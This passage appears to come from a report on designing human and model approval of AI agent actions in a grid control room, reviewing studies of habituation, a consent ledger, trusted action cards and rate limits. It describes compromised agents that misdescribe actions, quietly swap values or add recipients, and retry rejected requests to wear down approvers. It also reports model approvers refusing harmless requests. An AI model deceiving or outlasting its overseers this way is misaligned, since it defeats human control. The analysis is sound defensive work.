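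People respond less and less to even a prominent warning if it keeps recurring without consequences, a tendency called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention for longer.

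An approval card that looks different every day is easier to fake, so the control room could keep the layout fixed and vary only the appearance of the warning line.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in crowded pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Operators in a control room with a good AI system might see a dangerous recommendation less than once in a thousand requests, and hardly any laboratory study of approvals makes them nearly that rare.

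### The ledger study

The most detailed evidence on approvals of AI actions comes from an experiment that Hossain and colleagues published in November 2026. They had built the Cumulative Consent Ledger, whose monitor traces a file back to the data it came from, and they tested whether people make better decisions when they see that history.

They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces:

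- a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action;
- a prompt with the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient;
- a full log, which added the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in order of time;
- the ledger, which had the same facts as the log but linked the relevant ones in a single statement above the buttons.

According to the ledger's statement in the invoice example, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. This was not labeled a violation, so the reviewer had to compare the statement with the instruction to send only totals, which appeared at the top of the screen.

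Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
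| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw only a conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log, so most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all.

It is less certain that the ledger's arrangement of the facts helped. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes zero. Only 20 people used each interface, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. They are more confident that the ledger saved time, about five seconds per decision, though the lower end of that interval is close to zero.

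The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several files. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

All four interfaces displayed genuine information, although the simpler ones left much of it out. The study therefore tested whether people recognise a policy violation, not whether they notice a tampered screen. The dispatcher is in a similar situation when an attacker controls the AI system but the card accurately shows N-41.

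With the ledger, people rejected 14.2% of legitimate requests, which matters more in practice than it seems to in the table. If one request in a thousand were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, they would reject about 140 legitimate requests for every unsafe one they received. Real reviewers would probably become more lenient long before that, and would then miss more of the unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 40 requests would also take 22 minutes of a shift.

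In another 2026 experiment, cited by Hossain and colleagues, Li, Dai and colleagues found that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, also in 2026, tested an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's log faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

### Programs and language models as approvers

Like the designers of the Verifiable Action Card, Kodathala and colleagues wrote programs to use in place of human participants. One program compares the entire card with the card the user's task should produce. It never overlooks anything, so the researchers treat its results as an upper limit on what a person could achieve.

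One study tested an approver that reads prompts perfectly on 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, with the compromised AI agent always claiming to be doing what the user had asked. The attack succeeded 54% of the time with a narrated prompt and 3% of the time with the trusted card. All of the successful attacks with the card used actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone. A trusted card therefore helps a perfect reader a great deal, while a narrated prompt barely helps.

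Another program simulates an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. The trusted card did not help this approver, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded.

The researchers also tested 15 current language models from nine companies as approvers. The test is realistic because some AI agents already send approval requests to a model instead of a person. Each model received the user's request and a proposed action. The test cases included 23 attacks and 11 slightly unusual but harmless requests, such as a large payment the user had asked for.

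| | Agent's description only | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13–52% | 90–100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Some attacks were impossible to detect from the agent's description. For example, the agent might add a second recipient without mentioning it. When shown the trusted card, the models did worst on attacks in which the agent replaced a value with a plausible one, accepting about one in eight. Swapping N-14 for N-41 would be such an attack.

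Most of the false refusals came from how the researchers prepared the test. To avoid real content, they filled emails and files with text such as "report placeholder". The card displayed this text but the agent's description did not, so many models objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. Of 103 refusals of harmless cards, 88 were for this reason. Without them, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders cannot explain the high detection rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

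None of this is evidence about how people behave. The models had instructions to compare the action with the user's request and refuse anything that did not fit, and they saw each case fresh, without a series of earlier approvals. They read the whole card every time, while a dispatcher might read only the title before approving. The simulated approvers make mistakes in some of the tests, but at a rate the researchers chose.

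A language model could still be useful as an extra check in the control room. All 6,120 decisions in the experiment, plus those of a model that the researchers later excluded, cost $8.48 in total. But the models in the experiment could compare the card with the user's own request, whereas a model in the control room would need another reference, such as the day's switching plan.

### When the AI system keeps asking

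An attacker who controls the AI system does not have to succeed at the first attempt. If the dispatcher rejects N-41, the system can ask again an hour later with a slightly different power level. Suppose an approver misses an unsafe request with probability p, and each of n attempts is independent of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 24.2%, the best result in the ledger study, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 56% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds about 94%.

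The assumption of independence is doubtful. The 24.2% is an average over different people and requests. If it came entirely from approvers who accept everything, while the others never made a mistake, repeating the request would not raise the attacker's chance of success above 24.2%. A dispatcher who has just rejected N-41 may be more suspicious the second time, but fatigue could make later attempts more successful than the first. The 56% is therefore best read as a warning that a low miss rate for one request can become a high one over a shift.

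Request limits reduce the number of attempts a malicious agent can make. Kodathala and colleagues tested such limits with a simulated agent that could try up to 30 different malicious requests in one session. The approver was a program that reads the main fields but sometimes misses a change. Without limits, the attack succeeded every time. Agent Step-Up, their approval system, allows only one open request per session, merges identical ones, accepts at most six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three rejections. With these limits, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

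That result follows largely from the assumed error rates. An approver who misses each request with a probability of 20%, one of the assumed rates, would approve at least one of three 49% of the time. The limits work, but they still allow the attacker about three attempts to get past an approver who makes mistakes.

A stricter lockout would allow fewer tries, but it would also stop an honest AI system more often. If dispatchers rejected 14% of good recommendations, as the volunteers did, they would reject five or six of the 40 in a shift. A lockout after three rejections would then shut off the AI system on most days even without an attack. The control room could instead count repeated requests for the same equipment and show "you rejected this breaker at 14:20" on the card for N-41. After a second rejection, the request could go to a supervisor.

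### Asking less often

The usual answer to approval fatigue is to ask people less often, because too many prompts lead some users to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had allowed the agent to act without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to be useful. These counts don't measure how common either problem is among all users, because people mostly write such reports when something goes wrong.

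Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of supervising an agent on 113 people with no professional software background. One group was asked to approve each action, another left the decisions to an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance. The rules assigned "allow", "ask" or "never" to each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

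The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than requiring approval for every action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also did not reliably save time, counting the time spent setting them.

People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. The study compared complete designs, so it could not isolate why these participants approved more than those who saw every action. Having written the rules may have made them feel that the system had already filtered out the worst actions.

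The effect of removing prompts depends on which ones are removed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more careless with each prompt. With prompts for every action, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62% with no prompts. Limiting prompts to amounts and new payees brought the figure to 31%, but most of those successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The numbers depend on how quickly the approver becomes careless, which the researchers had to guess. For the control room, this supports removing approval only from actions that engineers have made safe in some other way, such as a small transfer that the controller limits.

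Long sequences of actions raise the question of how many times to interrupt them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. When the agent stopped for checks at points chosen by a mathematical model, people finished 13.5% faster than with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to think back over. The gains came mainly when errors occurred early in a task, and late errors took slightly longer to deal with.

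That approach is promising for a plan of 40 switching steps, but the study measured time and preference, not whether people caught more attacks. Its agents could also redo a wrong step, but if the dispatcher finds at step 20 that step 12 opened the wrong breaker, customers may already have lost power.

### Delays, explanations and second approvers

Some designers disable the "approve" button for a few seconds to make people read. In the ledger study, people with more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because people with the ledger were faster than those with the log and did at least as well.

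Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a delay more directly. Some of their 199 participants had to wait for an AI system's advice, some had to decide for themselves before seeing it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than when they were shown the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A delay on every card would probably annoy dispatchers, who would look elsewhere until the button lit up, and it could be harmful when S-3 is overheating. A delay makes more sense for unusual requests, such as the first one for a particular breaker.

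Removing the AI system's explanation cut the success rate of attacks from 54% to 5% for the simulated approver that believes whatever the agent writes. It made almost no difference for the language models, none of which changed more than two of its 34 decisions. People are probably somewhere between the two, but neither result shows where. Until someone tests this with people, hiding the explanation by default and letting the dispatcher open it is a reasonable compromise.

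A second approver is the most burdensome remedy. If two people each miss 24.2% of unsafe requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 5.9%. An attacker who tries three times would then get at least one unsafe request approved about 17% of the time instead of 56%. But if each person approves 85.8% of legitimate requests, both approve only 73.6%, so more than a quarter would be rejected.

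As at Bybit, the two people's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same card and the second may assume that the first has checked it. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flying task. The crews were just as likely as the people working alone to follow a wrong computer instruction that other instruments contradicted, and to miss a problem that the computer had not pointed out.

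The supervisor should therefore do a different check instead of looking at the same screen as the dispatcher. Without knowing the dispatcher's answer, the supervisor could compare the request with the switching plan, or phone the substation and ask which breaker the crew there expects to open. This takes a few minutes, so it is practical only for the switching actions that could do the most damage.
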